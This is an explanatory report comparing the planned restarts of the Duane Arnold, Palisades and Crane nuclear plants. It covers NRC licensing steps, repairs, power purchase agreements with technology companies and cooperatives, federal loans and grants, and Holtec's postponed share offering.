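# The restarts of the Duane Arnold, Palisades and Crane nuclear plants compared

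## The three plants and what a restart requires

Duane Arnold in Iowa, Palisades in Michigan and the Crane Clean Energy Center in Pennsylvania are single-reactor nuclear power plants that closed between 2019 and 2022, each with years left on its licence. Their owners at the time told the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses reactors, that the closures were permanent. The present owners plan to restart them. Crane is the former Three Mile Island Unit 1; the 1979 accident happened in the neighbouring Unit 2.

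No commercial reactor is known to have produced electricity again after its owner began taking it out of service for good, the Associated Press reported in *US is reviving shuttered nuclear plants to meet growing electricity demand* (2026). By 30 November 2026, none of the three plants had done so, though Palisades had fuel in its reactor.

| | Duane Arnold | Palisades | Crane |
|---|---|---|---|
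| Owner | NextEra Energy (majority) | Holtec International | Constellation Energy |
| State | Iowa | Michigan | Pennsylvania |
| Capacity | 615 MW | about 800 MW | 835 MW |
| Closed | 10 August 2020 | 20 May 2022 | 20 September 2019 |
| Buyer | Google; a local cooperative takes the rest | Rural electric cooperatives | Microsoft |
| Federal loan | Up to $1.9 billion | Up to $1.5 billion | $1 billion |
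| Target date | First quarter of 2029 | End of 2026 (Energy Secretary's forecast) | 2027 |
| Current licence ends | February 2034 | March 2031 | April 2034 |

The target dates are not equally reliable. In April, the American Nuclear Society's *NRC shares Duane Arnold restart progress at public hearing* (2026) reported NextEra's date, a company plan more than two years off. World Nuclear News' *NRC completes environmental review of Crane restart* (2026) reported that Constellation said its work was ahead of schedule. The Palisades date is a politician's forecast. Arney (2026), in *U.S. Energy Secretary says Palisades will restart by end of 2026*, reported that Energy Secretary Chris Wright expected a restart by the end of the year and hoped for one by the end of November. The reactor was still cold at the end of November, and Holtec's announcement that it had entered cold shutdown, as covered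 in World Nuclear News' *Palisades enters cold shutdown on road to restart* (2026), gave no restart date.

Capacity here means electrical output in megawatts (MW). Sources give Palisades a capacity of 777 to 805 MW, and 800 MW is the figure that fits the Associated Press' combined total of 2.25 gigawatts. The Department of Energy's *Energy Department Closes $1.9 Billion Loan to Restart Duane Arnold Nuclear Plant* (2026) gives Duane Arnold's capacity as 615 MW, which is 5 MW more than the NRC's figure.

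Firm power is electricity that a buyer can count on at any hour, whatever the weather. A plant's capacity factor is its yearly output as a share of what it would produce at full power all year. Nuclear plants usually provide firm power and have high capacity factors, but a gas turbine that runs only on the hottest afternoons can be firm despite its low capacity factor. A power purchase agreement is a long-term contract to buy a plant's electricity on agreed terms. Decommissioning is the legal and physical process of taking a closed nuclear plant out of service and dismantling it, and the dismantling can wait for decades. According to the NRC's *Duane Arnold Energy Center*, NextEra planned to keep the plant in storage and not begin full dismantling until 2075. That delay is a large part of why the plant is still there to restart.

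### What counts as a restart

A restart is when a reactor runs again after its owner had told the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) that it was permanently closed. The owner does this by certifying first that it has stopped running the reactor for good, and then that it has taken the fuel out for good. Under American law, once the NRC has entered both certifications in its official file, the owner may neither run the reactor nor put fuel in it.

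The owner of a reactor in a long outage still has permission to run it, however many years it stands idle, unless the owner has certified both that operations will cease permanently and that the fuel is out of the reactor. The NRC's *Criteria To Return Retired Nuclear Power Reactors to Operations* (2021) notes that some owners filed the first certification and changed their minds before filing the second. At that time, no owner had filed both and then asked to operate again.

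An uprate raises the output of an operating reactor. In October 2026 Google signed a 20-year power purchase agreement to support 890 MW of uprates at 11 Constellation reactors (Patel, 2026, *Google Deal Backs 890 MW of Constellation Nuclear Uprates*). The uprates total more capacity than Crane has, at an average of about 80 MW per reactor, and none of the 11 reactors has to regain permission to operate.

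A restarted reactor keeps its old licence, which the NRC modifies but does not cancel when a plant closes, whereas a new reactor needs a new licence and years of construction. Todd Allen, a nuclear engineer at the University of Michigan, told the Associated Press that a restart is a fairly quick way to get a lot of electricity and is cheaper than building a large new reactor.

Restarting a plant under its old licence does not extend the expiry date, however. If the plants restart on their target dates, Palisades will have a little over four years left on its licence, Duane Arnold about five and Crane six or seven. Google's contract at Duane Arnold runs for 25 years. The business case therefore depends on licence renewals that the NRC has yet to grant. Constellation wants to run Crane until 2054, and Holtec speaks of at least 30 more years at Palisades.

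### Why the plants closed early

All three closed largely because their electricity seemed too expensive, in the Associated Press' account. The details differ.

Exelon, from which Constellation later separated, shut Crane in September 2019 because of what Nuclear News' *Crane restart boosted by $1B LPO loan* (2025) calls economic difficulties. Other plants with a single operating reactor closed around the same time, including Oyster Creek in 2018 and Pilgrim in 2019. Crane was running well when it closed. *Returning the Crane Clean Energy Center to an Operating License Basis*, by Dennis Moore, Constellation's licensing lead for the restart, gives a capacity factor of over 99% in the plant's last year and a payroll of about $60 million a year for more than 600 full-time staff. At that level of output, wages alone came to roughly $8 per megawatt-hour, and Crane had no second operating reactor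 to share the expense.

In 2018, NextEra and the utility Alliant Energy agreed to end their power purchase agreement for Duane Arnold in 2020 instead of 2025, according to World Nuclear News' *NextEra initiates regulatory process to restart Duane Arnold*, and NextEra scheduled the plant's closure for October 2020. The plant generated about 9% of Iowa's electricity. On 10 August 2020, a derecho (a fast-moving, widespread windstorm) wrecked the cooling towers. The reactor was undamaged, but with only weeks left before the scheduled closure, the plant did not return to service.

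Replacing Duane Arnold with cheaper sources, including wind, was supposed to save Iowa customers $300 million in energy costs. NextEra says the restart will not return those costs to them, because they will bear none of the cost of the power that Google buys. This assurance covers only Google's share. Central Iowa Power Cooperative, whose customers are also Iowans, will buy the rest on the same terms as Google, World Nuclear News reported in *Duane Arnold restart underpins NextEra Energy and Google collaboration*.

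Palisades closed in May 2022, when its owner, Entergy, left the wholesale electricity market. Almost nine years remained on the plant's licence. Holtec bought the plant to dismantle it and had the fuel removed from the reactor within weeks, but did nothing irreversible. Michigan officials, who wanted to keep the jobs and the energy, encouraged the company to reopen the plant and provided state money.

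### What a restart requires

**The licence.** The NRC had no standard procedure for reviving a closed plant. George Berka, a member of the public, petitioned it in December 2018 to write one, and 30 of the 33 comment submissions on the petition supported him. The NRC refused in May 2021. It agreed that there was "no explicit process", but no statute or regulation prohibited a return to service, so an owner could apply under the existing rules. The agency expected few requests, if any, because the industry had shown little interest. Holtec proposed a path for returning Palisades to service in early 2023, according to the NRC's *Palisades Nuclear Plant*.

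Owners have had to seek permission to restart through regulatory procedures made for other purposes. They ask for an exemption from the rule that ends the right to operate, so that they can make a one-time withdrawal of the two certifications. They also ask for licence amendments to restore what the NRC removed after the closure. The NRC's *Draft Environmental Assessment and Draft Finding of No Significant Impact* (2026) describes this process at Duane Arnold. After the plant closed, the agency issued ten amendments to fit the licence to decommissioning. NextEra has requested three amendments to reverse those changes. One would restore the operating conditions and technical specifications (the limits within which operators must keep the reactor), another the security plan, and the third the emergency plan. The exemption and the amendments would take effect on the same day.

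Constellation has asked for the same combination of one exemption and three amendments at Crane. Holtec needed more approvals at Palisades, including a transfer of control of the licence and permission to repair the steam generators.

Berka wanted a revived plant to meet the safety standard in force when it last ran, while opponents of the petition wanted it to meet the latest one. The NRC adopted neither standard and said that it would review each request against the applicable requirements. According to Moore, the amendments at Crane mostly restore the emergency and security plans that the NRC had approved before the shutdown. Edwin Lyman of the Union of Concerned Scientists objects that most American plants date from 1970 to 1990 and were designed for the natural disasters of that era, and that extreme weather is now more frequent and severe. He told the Associated Press that owners could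 restore the plants to operable condition if they set the right level of safety and paid for it, but that this was not happening.

The NRC requires a restarted plant to meet rules that apply to the operating fleet, in addition to conforming to its old design. Moore's list for Crane also includes FLEX, the portable backup equipment that American plants adopted after the 2011 Fukushima accident. Lyman argues that this is too low a standard for plants of this age, a criticism that also applies to much of the operating fleet.

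Before a restart, owners have to repair equipment that has sat unused for years and replace what was dismantled. Crane is in comparatively good condition. Workers had drained and de-energised most major systems but removed no major component, and a 2024 inspection found nothing abnormal in the steam generators, which date from 2009. The plant does need new main power transformers. Duane Arnold has lost its cooling towers, large transformers and several support buildings, but its reactor, control and turbine buildings still stand. World Nuclear News reported in *Palisades enters final stage of work before restart* (2026) that Holtec had finished the last of its major projects at Palisades by early July 2026, leaving maintenance, testing and inspection.

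A closed plant keeps only the training needed for decommissioning, and its owner no longer has to maintain a control-room simulator. To restart the plant, the owner must rehire staff, rebuild the courses and have the simulator ready for the NRC to inspect. Constellation is also seeking accreditation of its training from the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, an industry body. Emergency staff must also demonstrate that they can do their jobs. Under Moore's schedule, the NRC and the Federal Emergency Management Agency would evaluate a full exercise at Crane in February 2027, before final approval of the emergency plan.

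Much of this happens while the plant is still legally in decommissioning. In Moore's sequence, the owner restores equipment and programmes, the NRC inspects them, and the owner then sends a letter on its readiness to operate. The NRC approves the exemption and amendments together only after that letter. The owner therefore applies for the licence before anything else but receives it near the end of the process. Even then the plant "would not yet be operating", according to NRC staff slides for a public meeting, *Potential Duane Arnold Energy Center Restart* (2026).

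Duane Arnold and Crane both moved their spent fuel into dry storage casks, so each needs a fresh load. The NRC had limited Crane to used fuel, so Constellation had to change the plant's licence before it could bring new fuel onto the site. An owner may not load fuel into a reactor until it has withdrawn its certifications.

The crew at Palisades has loaded 204 fuel assemblies and bolted down the reactor vessel head. The plant is now in cold shutdown, with the coolant at atmospheric pressure and below 93 °C. The crew still has to finish testing the control and safety systems, bring the coolant up to operating temperature and pressure, start the chain reaction, connect the generator to the grid and raise the power in stages.

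Even if its power lines are still in place, a restarted plant needs interconnection rights, which entitle it to deliver a set amount of power to the grid. The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), which regulates interstate electricity markets, oversees these rights. FERC let Constellation transfer 760 MW of rights to Crane from a plant in Philadelphia, according to World Nuclear News' *NRC and FERC boosts for Crane Clean Energy Center project* (2026). NextEra obtained a FERC waiver for Duane Arnold in August 2025 and later an order from Iowa's regulators, according to the Corridor Business Journal's *Iowa regulators clear key hurdle for Duane Arnold nuclear restart*.

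### How much electricity the plants would produce

A year has 8,760 hours. At a capacity factor of 90%, a plant produces as much as it would in 7,884 hours at full power. Multiplying by capacity gives the yearly output in megawatt-hours, and a million of those make one terawatt-hour (TWh):

- Duane Arnold: 615 MW × 7,884 hours = 4.85 TWh
- Crane: 835 MW × 7,884 hours = 6.58 TWh
- Palisades: 800 MW × 7,884 hours = 6.31 TWh

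Together, the three plants would generate about 17.7 TWh a year at a 90% capacity factor. The 90% is an assumption, because nobody has operating data for a reactor revived from decommissioning. Each percentage point changes the total by about 0.2 TWh. Crane's 99% would be too high as a long-run figure, because it allows for less than four days of lost output a year, too few for the refuelling that Crane used to do every two years.

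An annual output of 17.7 TWh averages 2,025 MW, but each plant will run near full power for long stretches and then shut down to refuel. During those weeks, its customers will need electricity from other sources.

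## Who buys the power and on what terms

Google, Microsoft and three rural electric cooperatives (utilities owned by their customers) have signed contracts for power from the plants. Google and Microsoft want the electricity for data centres, and the cooperatives want it for rural homes and businesses. None of the buyers has disclosed a price.

### The contracts

NextEra announced Google's 25-year contract to buy power from Duane Arnold on 27 October 2025. Central Iowa Power Cooperative (CIPCO) will buy the rest of the plant's 615 MW on the same terms, but NextEra Energy (2025) did not state how much each would get. Corridor Business Journal's *NextEra, Google power purchase agreement propels Duane Arnold restart hopes* includes an estimate of 50 MW for CIPCO, which would leave about 565 MW for Google.

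CIPCO also owns 20% of the plant, and Corn Belt Power Cooperative owns another 10%. On 24 October 2025 both agreed to transfer their stakes to NextEra, which owned the other 70%. In exchange, NextEra will take on their decommissioning liabilities, S&P Global (2025) reported. The cooperatives had concluded that putting their money elsewhere would benefit their members more than putting it into Duane Arnold, according to NextEra Energy's *Application for Order Consenting to Direct Transfer of Licenses* (2025).

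NextEra estimated the full cost of decommissioning at $1.04 billion, spread through 2080. Its own decommissioning fund held about $617 million, and it calculated that decades of investment returns would make this enough. The applicants therefore asked the NRC to let the two cooperatives keep their separate funds and spend them on their members. The NRC's *Order Approving Direct Transfer of Licenses and Conforming Amendment*, dated 30 March 2026, allows the change of ownership but lapses after a year unless the parties complete the deal or obtain an extension.

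A 30% stake would normally entitle its holders to 30% of the output, or about 185 MW. As customers, the cooperatives will get about 50 MW but will not have to pay for any of the repairs. The other 135 MW can go to Google.

Microsoft signed a 20-year power purchase agreement for Crane in September 2024, which led Constellation to announce the restart. The Brattle Group, a consultancy, estimated that the restart would add $16 billion to Pennsylvania's GDP, according to World Nuclear News' *Crane Clean Energy Centre on track for ahead-of-schedule restart*. Some accounts mistakenly give that figure as the value of the contract. Constellation is investing $1.6 billion in the restart.

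The Palisades contracts are the oldest. Holtec announced its agreement with Wolverine Power Cooperative, which serves rural Michigan, on 12 September 2023, and Axios (2023) was first to report it. Wolverine was to take two thirds of the electricity and its partner Hoosier Energy, which serves customers in Indiana and Illinois, the rest, according to ExchangeMonitor's *Holtec announces power purchase agreement for Palisades; plant still needs DOE loan* (2023). Wolverine's share has since fallen to 54%. Nuclear News' *Will Palisades be the “comeback kid”?* (2025) gives 435 MW for Wolverine and 370 MW for Hoosier.

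Together the two cooperatives will buy everything Palisades produces, at a fixed price, for as long as the plant has a licence. That includes any renewals, according to Holtec Decommissioning International's *Application for Order Consenting to Transfer of Control of License* (2023). Holtec plans to seek an extension from 2031 to 2051, and if the NRC grants it, the cooperatives will buy power from Palisades for about as long as Google will from Duane Arnold. The cooperatives are paying for both energy, the megawatt-hours the plant generates, and capacity, the right to count the plant towards the supply a utility must have ready for peak demand.

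### Why an owner wants a contract first

A nuclear plant needs the same staff, maintenance and security whatever the market price of electricity, so a fall in that price comes almost entirely out of profit. If Crane generates 6.58 TWh a year, a drop of $10 per megawatt-hour would cost Constellation about $66 million a year, more than the plant's payroll before it closed.

The owner of a closed plant also has to spend heavily for years before it has anything to sell. NextEra signed the Google contract for Duane Arnold more than three years before the target date for full operation. Because of the contract, NextEra and its lenders know roughly what each megawatt-hour will bring in. Otherwise, the company would be betting on the price of electricity in Iowa in the 2030s and 2040s. Nick Culp, a Holtec manager, likewise said the company needed the Palisades contracts for long-term revenue because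 energy markets can be volatile.

Google's head of energy, Peterson Corio, wrote in *Why we're backing America's existing nuclear plants* (2026) that long-term purchases give projects the certainty they need to line up suppliers, train workers and raise money cheaply.

Under its power purchase agreement, Google will buy power from Duane Arnold once the plant is operating, so on the published terms NextEra carries the risk that the repairs cost too much or take too long. NextEra's executives declined to tell investors what the restart would cost. John Ketchum, the chief executive, compared touring the plant to taking a lock off a door, which understates the work needed at a site with no cooling towers.

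### What the buyer gets

Wolverine and Hoosier have to supply their members at all hours, and the contracts give them a large block of power at a price that will not rise with the market. If the market price falls below the contract price, they will have overpaid.

Google and Microsoft also get price certainty, but not a private supply of electricity. Duane Arnold will deliver its output to the regional grid, as Google (2025) said when it announced the deal, and Crane will do the same in Pennsylvania. Nobody can trace power on the grid to a particular plant. The contract matches a data centre's consumption to a reactor's output in the accounts, but the data centre draws on whatever the grid supplies, so Google's computers will keep running when Duane Arnold shuts down to refuel.

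Google is building a data centre in southwest Cedar Rapids, a few miles from Duane Arnold, and has proposed another closer to the plant. Bill Orlove, the plant's spokesperson, told the Corridor Business Journal that all of the power would be used in Iowa. That reasonably describes where the customers are, though the regional grid extends beyond the state.

The contract also lets Google say that it has added carbon-free supply to the grid to go with its new demand. This is a large part of a restart's appeal, because a contract with a running plant adds no supply unless the plant would otherwise have closed.

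Duane Arnold alone could not supply the largest operating AI data centre. At a 90% capacity factor, the plant would average about 550 MW. Epoch AI, a research group, estimated in *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* that Colossus 2, the largest, had 946 MW of IT power in September 2026. IT power covers only the computing equipment, so the site needs more for cooling. Together, the three restarted plants would average about 2,025 MW, enough to supply roughly two data centres of that size.

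### What the power costs

NextEra has given investors one figure that helps to show how valuable the Duane Arnold contract is. It expects the plant to add up to 16 cents a share to its adjusted earnings each year, on average, over the first ten years of operation. In the third quarter of 2025, S&P Global reported, adjusted earnings of $2.35 billion came to $1.13 a share, which implies about 2.08 billion shares. The rest is arithmetic:

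- 2.08 billion shares × $0.16 = about $333 million a year
- $333 million ÷ 4.85 million megawatt-hours = about $69 per megawatt-hour

This figure is an upper estimate of profit, not a price, and it depends on the 90% capacity factor. Google and CIPCO would also have to cover the plant's running costs, which would raise the price, while the federal tax credits NextEra expects for the output would lower it. Even so, the profit per megawatt-hour is high for a plant that closed because its electricity was too expensive, which suggests that Google is paying well for the power.

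There is no comparable figure for Crane or Palisades. Holtec has said that the Palisades price is fixed but has not disclosed it. Federal grants offset part of the cost to the cooperatives.

### Do technology companies drive the restarts?

An article from the City University of New York's journalism school describes all three plants as restarting to meet demand from data centres. That is true of Duane Arnold, which NextEra's executives had been discussing restarting since at least 2024 to supply data centres and other large customers. Google says its contract makes the investment possible.

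The case that a power contract led to the restart is nearly as strong at Crane, where the restart announcement followed the Microsoft contract. Interest in the plant was older, however. Governor Josh Shapiro said his administration had been working since 2023 to bring Crane back, with Constellation and PJM, whose grid covers 13 states in the mid-Atlantic and Midwest. The contract seems to have secured a restart that was already under consideration.

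Holtec bought Palisades on 28 June 2022 and applied for federal money a week later. Holtec admitted in the application, *Palisades Resurrection Grant Request to the U.S. Civilian Nuclear Credit Program* (2022), that the request did not conform to the rules because the company did not yet have much of the plant's operating information.

Holtec's plan depended on state and federal support. Michigan would provide $300 million to start the work and arrange a power purchase agreement lasting at least 20 years to protect the plant from market prices. The Department of Energy would then award a grant of about $2 billion, and a federal loan would fund the project until the grant arrived. Holtec wrote that established nuclear operators were enthusiastic about a restart but feared how the stock market would react to an uncertain project that nobody had tried before. As a privately owned company, Holtec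 did not have that problem, but it still had to reassure its banks and insurers.

By December 2023, Holtec had sold all of Palisades' future output to two electric cooperatives, Wolverine and Hoosier, and none to a technology company. That month it told the NRC that it would pursue the restart in earnest only if it received a conditional commitment for a federal loan guarantee. In an August 2026 progress announcement, Holtec credited the restart to Michigan's money, the federal loan and the contracts with the two cooperatives (Holtec, 2026).

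A restart needs a buyer that will commit to purchasing the power for decades, but the buyer does not have to be a technology company. At Palisades, the buyers were cooperatives that relied on federal grants. Technology companies can make the same commitment without a grant, and they have often done so lately.

The largest example is Google's agreement to support uprates at Constellation's reactors in Illinois, Pennsylvania and New Jersey. Constellation will invest more than $4.3 billion, according to World Nuclear News' *Google and Oracle deals support long-term US plant operations* (2026), and expects to finish the first uprate by 2028. Google says all the uprates will be complete before the end of 2032. A separate 15-year agreement covers 2,700 MW from Constellation plants that are already running. Amazon had signed a 20-year contract a few days earlier to support a 190 MW expansion at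 Calvert Cliffs in Maryland, so the two companies are backing almost 1.1 GW of expansions in total, according to Walton's *Constellation, Google strike 890-MW nuclear deal in PJM* (2026).

That is nearly twice the capacity of Duane Arnold. The agreements are good evidence that technology companies want nuclear power. They also suggest that restarts are a small part of what those companies are buying, if only because few closed plants are fit to reopen.

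Other kinds of companies have also begun to sign nuclear power contracts. In June 2026 Walmart agreed to buy 176 MW from Constellation's Dresden plant, mainly for a distribution centre in Illinois, according to the American Nuclear Society's *Second-quarter updates from Constellation*. Constellation called it the first nuclear contract with a large retailer.

### Who gains and who pays

Peterson Corio promises that other customers will pay none of the cost of the Constellation uprates, and NextEra makes a similar promise about the power Google buys from Duane Arnold. Joe Dominguez, Constellation's chief executive, goes further and says the uprates will benefit everyone on the grid at private expense.

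These assurances cover the cost of the plants, but not the data centres' effect on other customers' electricity prices. If Google's new data centres in Iowa use as much power as Google buys from Duane Arnold, they will use about 565 MW of the 615 MW that the restart adds. CIPCO has bought the remaining 50 MW. Other customers would then be roughly where they started. They would be better off than if Google had built the data centres without reviving a plant, but they would not gain a surplus of cheap power.

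One of the data centres is already under construction, but Duane Arnold is not due to restart until early 2029. If the data centre opens first, it will compete with other customers for the existing supply until the reactor starts.

Google's agreement for 2,700 MW of existing output is harder to defend as a benefit to other customers because it adds no capacity. Constellation argues that guaranteed revenue keeps operating plants economically viable. The early closures of Crane, Duane Arnold and Palisades lend weight to that argument, but it is weaker now that buyers are competing for nuclear power and fewer plants are at risk of closing.

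Dennis Wamsted, an analyst at the Institute for Energy Economics and Financial Analysis, a think tank, worries that power companies would be left with plants nobody needed if demand from data centres collapsed. He told CUNY that their shareholders would take losses first, and ordinary ratepayers could then have to pay.

How likely customers are to pay for a failed restart depends on who owns the plant. A regulated utility can ask its state commission to let it recover costs from customers. The NextEra subsidiary that is restarting Duane Arnold is separate from the group's regulated utility, which is in Florida, so Iowa households have no direct obligation to pay if the restart fails. Google's 25-year commitment also protects the plant from a fall in demand, although we can't tell how easily Google could leave without seeing the contract.

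Members of the cooperatives are the customers most directly exposed to the contract price. CIPCO will pay the same price as Google, which can afford more for electricity than a rural household can. If 50 MW of capacity yields about 0.39 TWh a year, each $10 per megawatt-hour that CIPCO pays above the market price would cost its members about $3.9 million a year. Andrew St. John, CIPCO's chief executive, says the plant will help it deliver reliable and cost-effective power. Members will save money if market prices rise above the contract price, which is quite possible because technology companies are building data centres in the state.

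Wolverine and Hoosier have made the same bet on a much larger scale. Their contracts cover the output of an entire 800 MW plant. If the fixed price were $10 per megawatt-hour above the market price, they would together pay about $63 million a year more than at market rates, before counting the grants.

In Wisconsin, Oracle has offered to take on some of this risk for other customers. It plans to subscribe to part of the output of NextEra's Point Beach plant and says it will absorb about $300 million in rising energy costs that utility customers would otherwise pay. State regulators still have to approve the arrangement.

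## Federal loans and the rest of the financing

The US Department of Energy has committed up to $4.42 billion in loans to the three restarts, which would return 2,250 MW to the grid. The loans come through its Office of Energy Dominance Financing, formerly the Loan Programs Office. Federal and state grants add about $1.6 billion for Palisades, most of it for the cooperatives that will buy the plant's power.

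### How a federal loan lowers the cost

Interest on the owner's loans builds up during the repairs, before the plant earns anything. Private lenders charge more when they doubt a borrower will repay, and even with a purchase contract in place, they have no completed restart to judge by. The federal government can offer lower interest rates because it borrows more cheaply than any company.

A borrower must repay a loan with interest but keeps a grant. A loan guarantee is a third party's promise to repay the lender if the borrower fails to. Reports on Palisades use both "loan" and "loan guarantee", and both are accurate. The department guaranteed a loan from the Federal Financing Bank, a government lender within the Treasury, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *N.J.-based Holtec plans IPO*. (The article describes the loan as $15 billion for new small reactors, apparently a mistake for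 the $1.52 billion restart loan.) Because one part of the government lends the money and another covers the loss, taxpayers would pay for a default.

A federal loan of this kind usually begins with a conditional commitment. The department says it intends to finance the project, but the company must first meet technical, legal, environmental and financial conditions. ExchangeMonitor's *Morning Briefing* (2024) reported these terms when Holtec received its commitment for Palisades in March 2024. At financial close, the two sides sign binding documents and the borrower can start to draw the money. Holtec reached financial close six months after receiving its commitment.

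Constellation received its loan commitment and closed the loan on the same day, 18 November 2025. Bloomberg Government's *Constellation Gets $1 Billion Loan to Open Three Mile Island* (2025) called the decision to speed up the funding rare. The Department of Energy's *EDF Project* summary for Crane attributes the decision to Constellation's strength as a borrower. Constellation backs the loan with its full credit and balance sheet, so it would have to repay it from its other earnings if Crane never ran.

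At Palisades, the borrower is Holtec Palisades LLC, the subsidiary that owns the plant. The Department of Energy's *EDF Project* summary for that loan mentions no similar backing from the parent company. When the department announced the Duane Arnold loan in September 2026, it said it had now completed four same-day deals under the Trump administration, which suggests that NextEra's was one.

### The three loans compared

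| | Duane Arnold | Palisades | Crane |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loan | Up to $1.9 billion | Up to $1.52 billion | $1 billion |
| Financial close | September 2026 | September 2024 | November 2025 |
| Loan per kilowatt of capacity | About $3,090 | About $1,900 | About $1,200 |
| Owner's stated restart cost | Declined to say (October 2025) | No current figure | $1.6 billion |

Palisades is the only one of the three plants whose loan has spanned two administrations. The Biden administration made the loan under an Inflation Reduction Act programme, and supporters stressed the climate benefits. The State of Michigan's *Gov. Whitmer Applauds Biden-Harris Administration Support for Reopening Palisades* (2024) projected that the plant would avoid 4.47 million tonnes of carbon dioxide a year.

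The Trump administration continued to pay out the Palisades loan, while emphasizing cheap power and winning the AI race. Energy Secretary Chris Wright released the second instalment in March 2025 (Nuclear News, *DOE releases $56.7M in second round of Palisades loan funding*, 2025). By the fifth, later that year, the total had reached $335 million (Power Technology, *Holtec's Michigan nuclear plant set for restart*), less than a quarter of the loan.

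Crane is the only plant whose loan can be compared with a current project cost. If fully drawn, the loan would cover 62.5% of Constellation's $1.6 billion cost, leaving the company to find $600 million elsewhere. The total cost is about $1,920 per kilowatt.

If NextEra draws its full loan, the loan alone would come to about 60% more per kilowatt than the entire cost of restarting Crane. NextEra has to replace Duane Arnold's cooling towers, and the plant is smaller, so the cost is spread over fewer kilowatts. If the loan covered the same share of the cost as Crane's loan does, the restart would cost about $3 billion, but NextEra has published nothing showing that it does.

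Holtec's figures date from its 2022 application for a federal grant, in which the most expensive item was a new steam generator at about $510 million. Holtec has since repaired the existing steam generators instead, so that budget is a poor guide to what it has spent. In December 2025, Holtec spokesman Nick Culp said the restart was under budget, according to FOX 17's *Restart remains on track*. His claim is hard to assess without knowing the budget, and the work has continued for almost a year since then.

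### What cheaper interest is worth

The actual saving from each loan is not public, because it depends on the rate the owner would have paid a private lender. An illustration gives the scale. Suppose that each owner borrows the full amount and saves one percentage point of interest, and that each plant runs at a 90% capacity factor:

- Duane Arnold: $19 million a year ÷ 4.85 million megawatt-hours = about $3.90 per megawatt-hour
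- Palisades: $15.2 million a year ÷ 6.31 million megawatt-hours = about $2.40 per megawatt-hour
- Crane: $10 million a year ÷ 6.58 million megawatt-hours = about $1.50 per megawatt-hour

The saving is this large only while the owner owes the whole loan. If the owner repays the principal in equal yearly amounts, it owes about half the loan on average, so the average saving is also about half as large.

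These savings are useful but probably too small to decide whether a plant reopens. At Duane Arnold, an interest rate two percentage points lower would save less than $8 per megawatt-hour, while NextEra's earnings forecast implies a profit of up to about $69 per megawatt-hour. The loan may matter more to an owner that would struggle to borrow $1.5 billion at any reasonable rate, and Holtec is the most likely of the three to be in that position.

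### Grants for Palisades

In September 2024 the US Department of Agriculture awarded about $1.3 billion to the two cooperatives that will buy power from Palisades, through Empowering Rural America, a programme for rural electricity suppliers. Wolverine received more than $650 million and Hoosier more than $675 million, although Hoosier is buying less of the power.

Spread over 20 years of output, $1.3 billion comes to about $10 per megawatt-hour. This figure is undiscounted, so a dollar in the twentieth year counts the same as a dollar today. Holtec's federal loan would have to save more than four percentage points of interest to be worth as much as the awards. The awards are probably the larger subsidy, though they have had much less attention than the loan.

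The Department of Energy denied Holtec's 2022 request for a grant of roughly $2 billion, according to ExchangeMonitor's *Expenses of Palisades restart detailed in FOIA trove shared by antinukers* (2023). Holtec then turned to the loan office, which meant it had to plan on repaying the money it spent on the restart. The awards to the cooperatives cover about two thirds of the sum Holtec had requested, but they reach it only indirectly, by helping its customers pay.

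Michigan has provided $300 million for the Palisades restart in two equal payments. Sources that report $150 million are counting only one of them. Dalton (2023), in *Michigan Budget Includes $150 Million To Support Nuclear Reactor Restart*, reported the first, which depended on federal support for the project. The following year Governor Gretchen Whitmer proposed another $150 million, according to Bridge Michigan, and signed it into law in July 2024, according to ExchangeMonitor's *Holtec to receive additional $150 million in state funding for Palisades restart* (2024). The state's list of uses includes repairs, fuel and training.

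Nuclear News reported in April 2025 that Holtec had secured more than $3.1 billion for Palisades. That is almost exactly the sum of the $1.52 billion loan, the cooperatives' $1.3 billion in awards and Michigan's $300 million. Holtec has to repay the loan and the awards belong to the cooperatives, so Holtec can spend only the state's money on the plant without having to repay it.

For Duane Arnold, S&P Global reported that NextEra is counting on federal tax credits for the plant's output, with a 10% bonus for projects in places that the law classifies as energy communities. NextEra receives the credits only if the plant runs, so they do not directly fund the repairs.

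### Holtec's postponed share sale

Holtec also tried to raise money from the stock market. On 10 July 2026 it filed a registration statement, the disclosure document a company must submit before it first sells shares to the American public. Renaissance Capital's *Nuclear plant equipment provider Holtec Nuclear files for an estimated $2.0 billion* (2026) estimated that the sale might raise up to $2.0 billion. When Holtec began pitching to investors on 8 September, it offered 50 million shares at $15 to $18 each, which would have raised $750 million to $900 million. It postponed the sale nine days later.

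Kris Singh, Holtec's chief executive, told the Financial Times that a market turn against AI data centres was a big factor in the postponement of the company's stock market launch. He said investors connect Holtec with data centres "rightly or wrongly", as reported in World Nuclear News' *Holtec postpones planned stock market launch* (2026). That connection doesn't apply to Palisades, because the cooperatives have bought the plant's entire output. Holtec's plans to sell small reactors are more exposed, since data centres are behind much of the new interest in nuclear power.

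Some evidence supports Singh's account. Goswami (2026), in *AI-related IPOs postponed as investors grow cautious*, reported that the main AI investments were holding up but that smaller deals further down the chain looked fragile. Moltzen (2026), in *Holtec Postponed Its IPO*, reported that Holtec's banks were also involved in the decision. Still, a chief executive would rather blame the market than the company, and investors had other reasons to hesitate. The Philadelphia Inquirer found that gains on financial investments produced about half of Holtec's $395 million profit in 2025. The company also expected its decommissioning work to decline in the near term because fewer plants are closing.

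Four days after the share offering was postponed, Holtec disclosed a problem with loading fuel at Palisades.

The restart kept its federal loan after the postponement, but Holtec had less money to absorb an overrun. In July, the company had not yet said how it would divide the offering's proceeds among its projects. The Inquirer gives Holtec's 2025 sales as $567 million, while Renaissance Capital gives its revenue for the year to March 2026 as $989 million. The Palisades loan is larger than either figure. Holtec has kept its registration statement on file and could try the offering again.

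### The dispute over public money

The Department of Energy argues that the loans will lower electricity costs, make the grid more reliable and bring plants back sooner. Its deputy secretary, James Danly, said that Duane Arnold's 615 MW would "drive down electricity costs". Officials made much the same case for Crane in the department's *Energy Department Closes Loan to Restart Nuclear Power Plant in Pennsylvania* (2025) and added that the plant would help the United States lead in AI.

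More supply tends to lower prices, but the loan contributes to this only if the plant would otherwise have stayed closed or reopened later. That is doubtful at Crane, where Constellation announced the restart 14 months before it got the loan and had borrowed none of the money by 30 June 2026, according to EconoTimes' *DOE Lists Up to $4.42 Billion in Loans* (2026).

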